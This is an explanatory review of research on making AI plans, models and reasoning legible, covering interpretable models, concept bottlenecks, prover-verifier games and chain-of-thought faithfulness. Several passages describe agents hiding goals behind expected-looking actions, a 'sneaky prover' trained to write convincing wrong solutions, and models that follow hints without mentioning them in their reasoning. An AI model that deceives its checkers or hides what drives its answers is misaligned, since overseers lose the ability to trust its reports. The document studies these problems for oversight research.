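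Suppose a warehouse robot is heading for a packing bay three squares east and three squares north. The observer thinks it is equally likely to be heading for a charging bay three squares west and three north. Moving one square takes a second, and a wall limits the robot's first move to north or east. Either start gets it to the packing bay in 6 seconds. Starting east would lengthen a trip to the charging bay from 6 seconds to 8.

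As with the robot arm, we assume that each extra unit of cost makes a choice about 2.7 times less likely. A robot going to the packing bay would then start east with probability 0.5, and one going to the charging bay would do so with probability 0.12. If the observer sees the robot go east, her probability for the packing bay rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), or about 0.81. If it goes north, her probability falls to 0.36. A robot going to the packing bay should therefore start east, which makes its goal more legible without any loss of efficiency.

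Now put a ramp to the east that slows the robot by one second. Starting east is no longer the best way to reach either bay, but it is an even worse way to reach the charging bay. It would give the packing bay a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.43 for starting north. A designer can combine speed and legibility by maximising:

ordinary reward + w × the observer's probability for the true goal

If the ordinary reward is minus one point per second and the designer counts the observer's probability only once, after the opening move, the slower start is worthwhile when w is above about 2.4. This means the designer must value complete certainty at more than about 2.4 seconds of the robot's time.

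*Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, by Miura and Zilberstein, proposed a method for balancing legibility against the underlying reward. The method builds the observer's beliefs into the agent's own, according to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026). Tracking another person's beliefs can make planning much slower. *Guess what I'm doing* (2022) introduced PoLMDP, a method that aims to handle uncertainty without too much computation. A PoLMDP agent maximises a "legible reward", which measures how legible each action is, according to *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025).

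Legible policies can look quite different from efficient ones. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) trained an agent to reach three goals in the corners of a grid. Under the ordinary policies, the agent went to a wall beside the goal and followed it. Under the legible policies, it followed a wall that showed which corner it was heading for, and for one goal it stayed in the middle of the grid to avoid approaching the other two.

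An agent can reveal its goal by leaving the observer's sight. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) simulated an observer who could see only part of a maze. In one case, the agent disappeared from a particular square, and the observer judged its true goal more likely because an agent with another goal would have been less likely to disappear there.

The observers in the grid and the maze were equations rather than people. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) does report that people could interpret legible behaviour better, but calls this evidence "initial".

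### Plans that hide a goal

Planners can hide a goal as well as reveal one, just as deceptive robot arms do. The 2018 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues places cooperative and secretive planning in the same framework:

| Kind of plan | What the observer is unsure about | What the agent tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | Whether the plan makes sense for a known goal | Stay close to a plan she would expect |
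| Predictable | How the agent will finish the plan | Leave as few ways to finish as possible |
| Legible | Which goal the agent has | Leave as few possible goals as possible |
| Goal-obscuring | Which goal the agent has | Leave as many possible goals as possible |

"Predictable" has a narrower meaning here than in the work on robot arms. When two routes around a table are equally good, both are explicable, but an observer can't predict which one the robot will take until it commits to one. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) presents plans whose first actions let people work out the rest. Those actions might look odd, so a plan can be predictable without being explicable.

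A van carrying cash could hide its destination as a robot arm can, for instance by driving towards the wrong bank for a while. But a thief with a copy of the van's planning software could run it for each bank and see which one produced the route he had watched. The survey calls a plan secure only if the software would produce the same observable behaviour whichever possible goal was the real one.

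Finding a plan that controls what an observer learns can be hard. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) proved that even deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, whether the agent wants to reveal its goal or conceal it.

The survey also implies two ways explicable planning could mislead a supervisor. An agent can look more explicable by taking unexpected actions where nobody can see them. It can also do what people expect while pursuing another goal. For example, a robot that delivers the linen by the usual corridor might also be mapping the building. A high explicability score means only that the visible actions fit the supervisor's expectations, so she would need other evidence to rule out hidden actions or other goals.

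### Explanations from language models

Recent work uses language models to put such explanations into words. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) describes earlier systems in which language models justified plans, answered "why not" questions and carried out model reconciliation. These systems depended on planners with separate, labelled actions and states, such as "tuck arm", so they do not transfer to a rover planning a continuous path over uncertain ground, whose plan has no such list of steps to compare with what a person believes.

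Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explained an agent's behaviour without access to the agent's model. They recorded what the agent did in different states and trained a simpler, interpretable model to imitate its behaviour locally. A language model then turned this imitation into a plain-English explanation. People who read the explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately.

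The agent in that study did not change its behaviour to make itself easier to follow. The explanation also described the imitation rather than the agent, and the imitation could match the agent's actions for different reasons. Such an explanation might help someone predict a routine delivery but fail when the agent and its imitation would act differently. Model reconciliation has a firmer basis because its facts come from the model that produced the plan, but an agent that is a language model has no ready-made list of such facts.

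## Must a model that people can read be less accurate?

Zhang, Guo and colleagues explained an agent by building a simpler model that imitated it and then describing that model. Engineers often explain predictive models the same way. They train a black box, a model too complicated for a person to follow, to predict something such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and then use a second model to explain the first. The alternative is to make the predictions with an interpretable model.

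Interpretable models include small decision trees, rule lists, which are series of if-then statements, and additive models, which give points for each fact about a case and add them up. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows an additive model with five items that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Anyone can check its sums on paper. The model adds a point for being 18 to 24 and another for having at least two prior arrests, and takes one away for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a 73 per cent risk of arrest.

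### When an explanation is not faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes. Rudin points out that a second model built to explain a black box cannot be completely faithful to it, because it would then be the same model and could replace it. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know which cases those are.

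An explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, and that its scores may be related to race only because age and criminal history are related to race. The explanation "high risk because he is black" could then match the scores well but misdescribe the calculation. The scores might still treat black defendants unfairly, but anyone who wanted to fix them would have to change inputs other than race.

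An explanation can also be accurate but give too little information. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. In Rudin's example, a picture's map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for the label "flute".

### The case against a trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact, such as a person's age. Her best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

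- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had similar rates of correct and false alarms to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found it by searching for the list with the lowest value of:

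share of training cases it gets wrong + penalty × number of rules

With a penalty of 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem in general, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype one entry in 100, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. Rudin suspects many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it.

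However, the comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence that readable models can match complex ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company didn't keep it secret. The comparison shows that secrecy didn't make COMPAS more accurate, but not that complexity never improves accuracy. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted just as well. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions by much more.

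Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Many different models often fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a reason to look for one, and accepts that finding it may be hard.

Others still hold that there is often a trade-off. *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, from Brookings, takes this view, and Agarwal's *Trade-offs between fairness and interpretability in machine learning* offers a mathematical argument. In Agarwal's formal framework, for any simple classifier, some more complex one is both fairer and more accurate. This contradicts Rudin less than it seems to, because the improvement can be too small to matter, and its size has to be measured from data.

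### What happened when people used the models

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both accuracy and how well people understood the models. They used records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail, and 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000. For both tasks, they assumed that officials could act on only a quarter of the cases, by tutoring students or inspecting houses, so they also measured precision, the share of the model's top-ranked quarter that really were failing students or expensive houses.

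| Measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 89% | 88% | 82% |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 77% | 77% | 58% |
| Houses, accuracy | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 85% | 78% | 78% |

A baseline that ignored the inputs was correct for 77 per cent of the students and 75 per cent of the houses, so the single tree improved little on it for the students. Logistic regression, an additive model, almost matched the best black box. The choice of interpretable model therefore mattered more than the choice between an interpretable model and a black box.

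The only large gap is the 7 points of precision for houses, and it may be overstated. Precision here is the share of houses ranked in the top quarter that were expensive, while recall is the share of expensive houses that were ranked in the top quarter. Since about a quarter of the houses were expensive, the two figures should be close, and for most of the models they nearly match. But the best black box had a precision of 85 per cent and a recall of 77 per cent, and it led the best interpretable model by only 3 points in recall.

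Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula. Everyone saw which inputs mattered most overall. Some also saw a SHAP diagram for the black box, a common after-the-fact explanation that shows how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. Participants had to guess the model's output for a new student or house and name the model's most important input.

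People did not do either task significantly better with the interpretable models. For guessing the output, the p-value was about .30 in both groups. People also rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing. Those who saw the tree diagram for house prices disagreed about which input was most important. Of the 76 people, 30 named one input, 24 another and 20 a third. With the linear formula, 71 of 84 gave the same answer. Bell and colleagues found that people often picked whatever was at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch.

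These results seriously challenge the assumption that people will understand a model because it is simple. They are weaker evidence that black boxes are just as easy to understand. A teacher can guess that a student with poor grades will fail without knowing anything about the model, and the list of important inputs revealed much of the answer to the second question. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants also misread that question. Neither task required people to find a missing factor like the one in COMPAS or to notice a wrong prediction.

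Both sets of comparisons are also several years old, so they do not show how newer black boxes for tabular data would do.

### Predicting through named concepts

Unlike the columns of a table, single pixels mean nothing to a radiologist, so a short rule list about pixels would be useless. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by splitting the prediction into two steps. The first part of the model scores a knee x-ray on ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. The second part grades the arthritis using only those ten scores, which are the bottleneck.

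A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that score and get a new grade. To build such a model, engineers need training images that someone has labelled with the concepts as well as the answers. They can train both parts together by minimising:

error in the final prediction + weight × error in the concepts

A low weight lets the model use the concept scores for whatever improves the final prediction, even if the score labeled "bone spur" no longer measures bone spurs. When Koh and colleagues set the weight too low for the x-rays, replacing the model's concept scores with the correct ones made its grades slightly less accurate.

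With a suitable weight, the x-ray model lost no accuracy. Its typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary neural network. A version that learned the two steps separately needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The bottleneck model was less accurate than an ordinary network when it identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. It got 19.9 per cent of the birds wrong, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network, and versions that kept more strictly to the concepts got about 24 per cent wrong.

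The bottleneck made the model less accurate on images like those used in training, but more accurate when the test images differed from them. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network got 63 per cent of the birds wrong and the bottleneck model 48 per cent, because wing colour is a better clue than scenery when the scenery changes.

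Correcting two concepts for each x-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But the corrections came from the dataset's labels, so no radiologist had to notice that a score was wrong. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of scores with a written caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on images from the classes the model most often got wrong. The experimenters chose that concept by looking up the right answer, so the gain shows that the classifier uses the caption, but not whether a person could correct the caption without being given the answer.

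A concept bottleneck is also only partly readable. The radiologist can see that the model found a bone spur, but not how it got from pixels to bone spur. The x-ray model also used a small neural network for the final step from concepts to grade.

### Turning a control policy into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees to copy neural networks that had already learned to play games or control simple machines. Unlike the second model in an after-the-fact explanation, the tree then replaces the network. It does not have to be faithful to the network, because the tree's own rules determine what happens.

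Their method, VIPER, has four steps:

1. Let the network play, and record what it does in each situation.
2. Train a tree to choose the same actions.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in the situations the tree gets into.
4. Add these examples to the collection, train a new tree, and repeat.

The third step matters because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation the network would never have reached. VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong move would lose more reward. The weight is the difference between the reward the network predicts for its own action and for the worst one. In the video game Pong, for example, these rewards might be 0.90 and 0.88 when the ball is far away, and 0.90 and −0.10 when it is about to pass the paddle. The differences are 0.02 and 1, so the second situation gets 50 times the weight.

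The trees performed well, but some were very large. A tree with three nodes (one question and two answers) got a perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart. Perfect play at Pong took 769 nodes, though 127 were enough to score 20 out of 21. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned about 4 per cent less reward than the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees are not the best possible compromise between size and performance, so part of the extra size or lost reward comes from the method.

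*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can work through 769 nodes in their head. But Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them. For a simplified version of Pong, a checking program found that a 31-node tree with a perfect score could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The researchers examined the case, added one node to the tree, and proved in under five seconds that the new tree would never lose. The original network did not have this flaw, but they could not check whether it had others.

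### Making a language model with fewer connections

Language models are much harder to read than any of these systems. They are transformers, neural networks with a huge number of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight has some effect, and each part of the network tends to be involved in many unrelated tasks.

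In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

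One task was to close quoted text with the correct quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One part detects the opening quotation mark and another records which kind it is. At the end of the text, the model locates the opening mark and copies its type.

A second circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers suspected that a very long list would dilute the signal. In tests, the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, as did dense models of similar ability. Specialists had predicted an error by reading how the model worked, which is a much stronger result than finding a small circuit alone.

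To check that the circuits were faithful, Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside a circuit at its average value and found that the model could still do the task. Removing the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance. They describe this test as imperfect. They studied only three circuits closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both readability and predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. They have begun linking sparse models to existing dense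 ones to help explain them, which again raises the question of whether the explanations accurately describe how the dense models work.

Explaining what a weight does in one task also doesn't explain what it does in others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

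### Readable to whom?

A judge can use a three-rule list without training. A concept bottleneck for x-rays suits a radiologist but would not help most patients, and only a specialist can trace a circuit in a transformer. Researchers often don't specify who should be able to understand a model. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, found that most explanation methods had been developed on standard datasets without a clear use or intended user. Counting rules, nodes or connections is easier than testing whether the intended reader understands the model, but it can be misleading, as shown by the people who misread Bell and colleagues' tree.

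The loss of accuracy depends largely on whether the inputs already mean something to people. It is usually small for tabular data with meaningful columns, and there was none for x-rays, where doctors had a standard list of things to look for. It was modest for identifying birds and for the running robot, although the robot's decision tree was far too big to read. For language models the trade-off is severe, and nobody knows whether the method would work for complex tasks such as writing a long program.

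Few studies have measured how accurate a person and a model are when they work together. A model that is 2 points less accurate could still lead to better decisions if its users corrected enough of its mistakes. However, Koh and colleagues only simulated those corrections, and Bell and colleagues did not ask for any.

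## Can language models be trained to write answers that people can check?

Many large language models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can check these steps if they are clear enough, even though they can't follow the model's weights. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get answers right can make its steps harder to check.

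Researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on word problems in grade-school maths, rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training the text was largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did little to keep the rest readable.

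People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, says people made nearly twice as many mistakes on the highly optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

### The prover-verifier game

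Kirchner and colleagues responded by training the model against a checker. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the model, and using it costs far less than asking people.

The prover has two roles, and its prompt tells it which one to play. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round of the game has four steps:

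1. Train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. Train the prover in both roles against this verifier.
3. Add the prover's new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training examples.
4. Return both models to their original state and start the next round.

Only the examples carry over from one round to the next, so any improvement comes from training the verifier on more convincing wrong solutions. The sneaky prover easily fools the first verifier. The next verifier is trained on those solutions, so the sneaky prover has to find a different kind of mistake.

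OpenAI illustrates this with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36, which is an easy mistake to spot. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that Shawna's age should be three times Aliya's, not five.

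The prover's reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others for the same problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions and the verifier's scores average 1:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Correct | 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
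| Wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A solution that scores above the average gets the difference between its score and the average if it suits the prover's role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Anything at or below the average gets −1. The helpful prover therefore loses a point for the third solution, which is correct but unconvincing. This pushes it towards solutions that the verifier can check, and may be one reason why the game reduces accuracy.

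Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward for the helpful role that always ranked correct solutions above wrong ones, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the sneaky style instead of looking for mistakes.

The game aims for completeness and soundness, two properties that computer scientists use to describe proofs. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties can hold. Real language models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so the researchers tested soundness by training new sneaky provers to attack the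 finished verifiers. The attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool.

The difference in size between the two models also matters. In the main experiment, training the prover had taken about 1,000 times as much computing power as training the verifier. Verifiers up to about 16 times larger gave similar results. With a ratio of 10,000 to 1, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were again hard to read, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself.

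### Could people check the solutions?

For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people and collected 15,983 judgements. Each person had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper, and never learned whether the judgement was right. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage of training. They left out four people whose judgements were no better than guesses.

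People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over the rounds of training. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people and was much less accurate. This is good evidence that training against a small model can help human readers too. The experiment also tested error detection directly, because half the solutions were wrong and people had to identify them.

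The evidence on the sneaky prover is much weaker. In a pilot study, only ten people, given a minute for each solution, judged its solutions less accurately in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have improved with practice or become tired, and tiredness alone could explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

The same pilot included a version of the game without separate roles, in which the prover only tried to get high scores from the verifier. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The sneaky role may therefore be important, although this evidence has the same flaws.

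The theory behind the game assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may get a check wrong even when told which check to make. People in Kirchner and colleagues' test also had very little time. Someone with ten minutes and a pencil might be able to check a messy solution, and then the game would help her less.

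### When is the legibility tax worth paying?

Training with the prover-verifier game made the model more accurate than it was at the start, but less accurate than training for correctness alone did. OpenAI says the helpful prover kept half of the gain from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60 per cent with the game and 80 per cent with correctness training alone. The legibility tax, the accuracy lost by making answers easy to check, was therefore about 20 percentage points.

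A less accurate model can still leave fewer mistakes in the finished work if people catch more of them. The share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is:

(1 − accuracy) × (1 − share of errors caught)

Here are some invented figures for 100 answers:

| | Ordinary model | Legible model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 85 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 15 |
| Share of errors caught | Half | Four-fifths |
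| Errors caught | 5 | 12 |
| Errors unnoticed | 5 | 3 |

The legible model makes five more mistakes, but people miss two fewer. If people caught only two-thirds of its mistakes, they would miss five, and the advantage would disappear.

People also have to redo the work when they catch an error. In this example, people using the legible model make seven more corrections but miss two fewer errors, so the model is worth using if an unnoticed error does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a caught one. That is likely for a drug dose but unlikely for a film recommendation. The calculation assumes people never reject a correct answer, but they sometimes do, especially when they can't follow it.

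By this standard, the drop in accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' study looks too large. Going from 80 to 60 per cent accuracy doubles the number of wrong answers, from 20 in 100 to 40. For fewer errors to go unnoticed, the share that people miss would have to fall by more than half. OpenAI's "nearly twice as many" suggests that clear solutions cut people's mistakes by almost half, so the number of unnoticed errors would hardly change, and people would have many more errors to correct. This is a rough estimate, because the published figures don't separate missed errors from correct solutions that people rejected.

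Kirchner and colleagues say that the true legibility tax may be smaller than they estimated, because their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. They tested only one set of fairly easy maths problems, all with known answers, so the tax for legal advice or a long computer program could be quite different.

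### One model to solve, another to explain

Mathematicians find a proof first, then write it up for readers, and rarely publish their scratch work. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that language models could do the same, and Kim and Lee tried it in February 2026.

Their system has a solver and a translator. They train the solver only to get the right answer and then leave it unchanged. The translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator plays a game like the original one. In its faithful role it must keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it must argue convincingly for a wrong one. The translator can't make the system much less accurate, because it gets a penalty whenever it changes the solver's answer.

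| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so there was almost no legibility tax. The system avoids this loss of accuracy by writing every solution twice, which takes more computing power.

The 22.3 per cent figure probably understates how well the ordinary game works. Kim and Lee used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and changed several details of the original training. They suggest that the model may also have done badly because it had no space to reason before writing its proof. A solver gives the new system that space, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than from dividing the work.

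The more serious problem is that nobody tested whether people could check the translations. Kim and Lee say only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and their own example shows why this isn't enough. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that people borrowed 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition, 42 + 126. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps and answered 126. Someone who checked only whether the last line followed from the one before could easily prefer the wrong solution.

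When the solver is wrong, the translator has to keep the wrong answer. In Kim and Lee's theory, it then makes that answer convincing, just as the sneaky translator does. The system relies on the verifier to reject the result. A person reading the translation would be in the verifier's position, but without its training on thousands of deceptive examples.

"Faithful" has a narrow meaning here, too. The translation must reach the same answer as the solver, but it need not describe how the solver got there. The two can therefore agree on the answer for different reasons, as can a black box and a second model that explains it.

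### Does readable text show how the model reasoned?

Someone checking a maths solution doesn't need to know how the model found it, because the answer is right if every step is valid. But people also read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted, for example whether it used a leaked answer or planned to do something its developers had forbidden. For that purpose, the text has to accurately describe the process that produced the answer, and clear writing doesn't guarantee this.

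Researchers have often tested faithfulness by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a reader would not know that it had influenced the answer.

Du and colleagues wanted to measure the importance of each step, not just whether the text mentioned a hint. They took an unfinished solution, had the model complete it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they added the next step and did the same again:

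importance of a step = chance of the original answer with the step − chance without it

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. When it first suggested an error in the problem setup, the chance of its final answer didn't change. When it later suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. Both sentences look like sensible self-checks, and a reader would struggle to tell which one affected the answer.

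In the smallest model's maths solutions, only about 2 per cent of steps were important, meaning that they changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues trained other language models to find these steps from the text, and looked at the 0.5 per cent of steps that each one ranked highest. In wrong solutions, 55 to 60 per cent of these top-ranked steps were important, compared with only 8 to 16 per cent in correct solutions. This may be partly because the model that wrote the solutions often made up a wrong answer in its last step, which is easy to locate.

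A solution can depend on a step that has no measured importance. If a model always works out 3 × 42 correctly when it needs to, writing the step down won't change its chance of reaching the right answer. The study used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, to write the solutions, and it used other models instead of people to judge the steps. It shows that reading the text is a poor way to find the decisive steps, but it doesn't show that the text is false.

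Du and colleagues also tested how a hint affected the model's answers about 100 stories in which people had behaved badly. The hint, which suggested that the person had done nothing wrong, raised the share of answers agreeing with that view from 37 to 95 per cent. The share of responses with at least one important reasoning step fell from 58 per cent without the hint to 15 per cent with it. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases the hint had already determined the answer.

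A model's reasoning may help some readers solve a problem but not others. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They showed the beginning of each to much weaker models and measured how often those models could finish the problem. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81 per cent of answers right but ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped the weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which got 70 per cent right, ranked first for how much its reasoning helped.

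Accuracy and helpfulness were only weakly opposed across the 12 models, and the models differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure a legibility tax. In maths, weak models were better at judging whether a solution was correct when it came from a model whose reasoning had helped them more. On graduate-level science questions, where a clear argument doesn't help a checker who lacks the facts to judge it, this advantage disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues allowed for the length of the reasoning.

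Reasoning that works well for training a small model may be hard for a person to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning for questions about dates and events. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which came third in Roytburg and colleagues' ranking, scored 3.46 out of 5 for how easily people could follow each step, compared with 4.84 for short, correct steps generated by a program. People also found R1's reasoning much more mentally demanding. Yet when the researchers used each kind to train four smaller models, R1's reasoning gave the best results for three of them, and the program's steps were among the least useful.

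This limits what we can conclude from Kirchner and colleagues' finding that text a small model could check was also easier for people to check. Their prover wrote short solutions to simple problems, whereas R1 produces long, repetitive text that changes approach partway through. Such text may give a small model more information to use but exhaust a human reader.

Developers can train models to write more readable reasoning. *ReFIne* (2025) describes a method in which the model first states its understanding of the problem, the relevant facts and a plan. Across four sets of problems, from grade-school maths to competition level, people preferred the resulting text and confirmed that the reasoning usually followed the plan. But a model can follow its stated plan and still leave out what determined its answer. Neither this study nor Bhambri and colleagues' had people look for mistakes.

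Training a model's reasoning to look good could also make it less informative. Kirchner and colleagues warned that such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions, which is another reason to leave its scratch work alone and translate it afterwards. The scratch work can still become hard to use. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Outside researchers can rarely investigate this. Roytburg and colleagues left the leading commercial models out of their study because the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning.

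## Do explanations lead people to trust AI advice when they should?

The people in Kirchner and colleagues' study only had to check maths solutions. Someone who uses AI advice at work also has to make a decision, and agreeing with the AI is usually the quickest way to make it. A readable explanation lets her check the advice, but she may accept the advice without reading the explanation, or read it and believe something false.

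Experiments therefore have to measure when people accept advice as well as how often. Suppose an AI adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without an explanation, a person accepts 70 per cent of the right answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. With an explanation, she accepts 90 per cent of each, which means 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. The last row of the table shows the case where an explanation helps her tell right answers from wrong ones.

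| Explanation | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct final answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Useful for judging | 72 | 6 | 86 |

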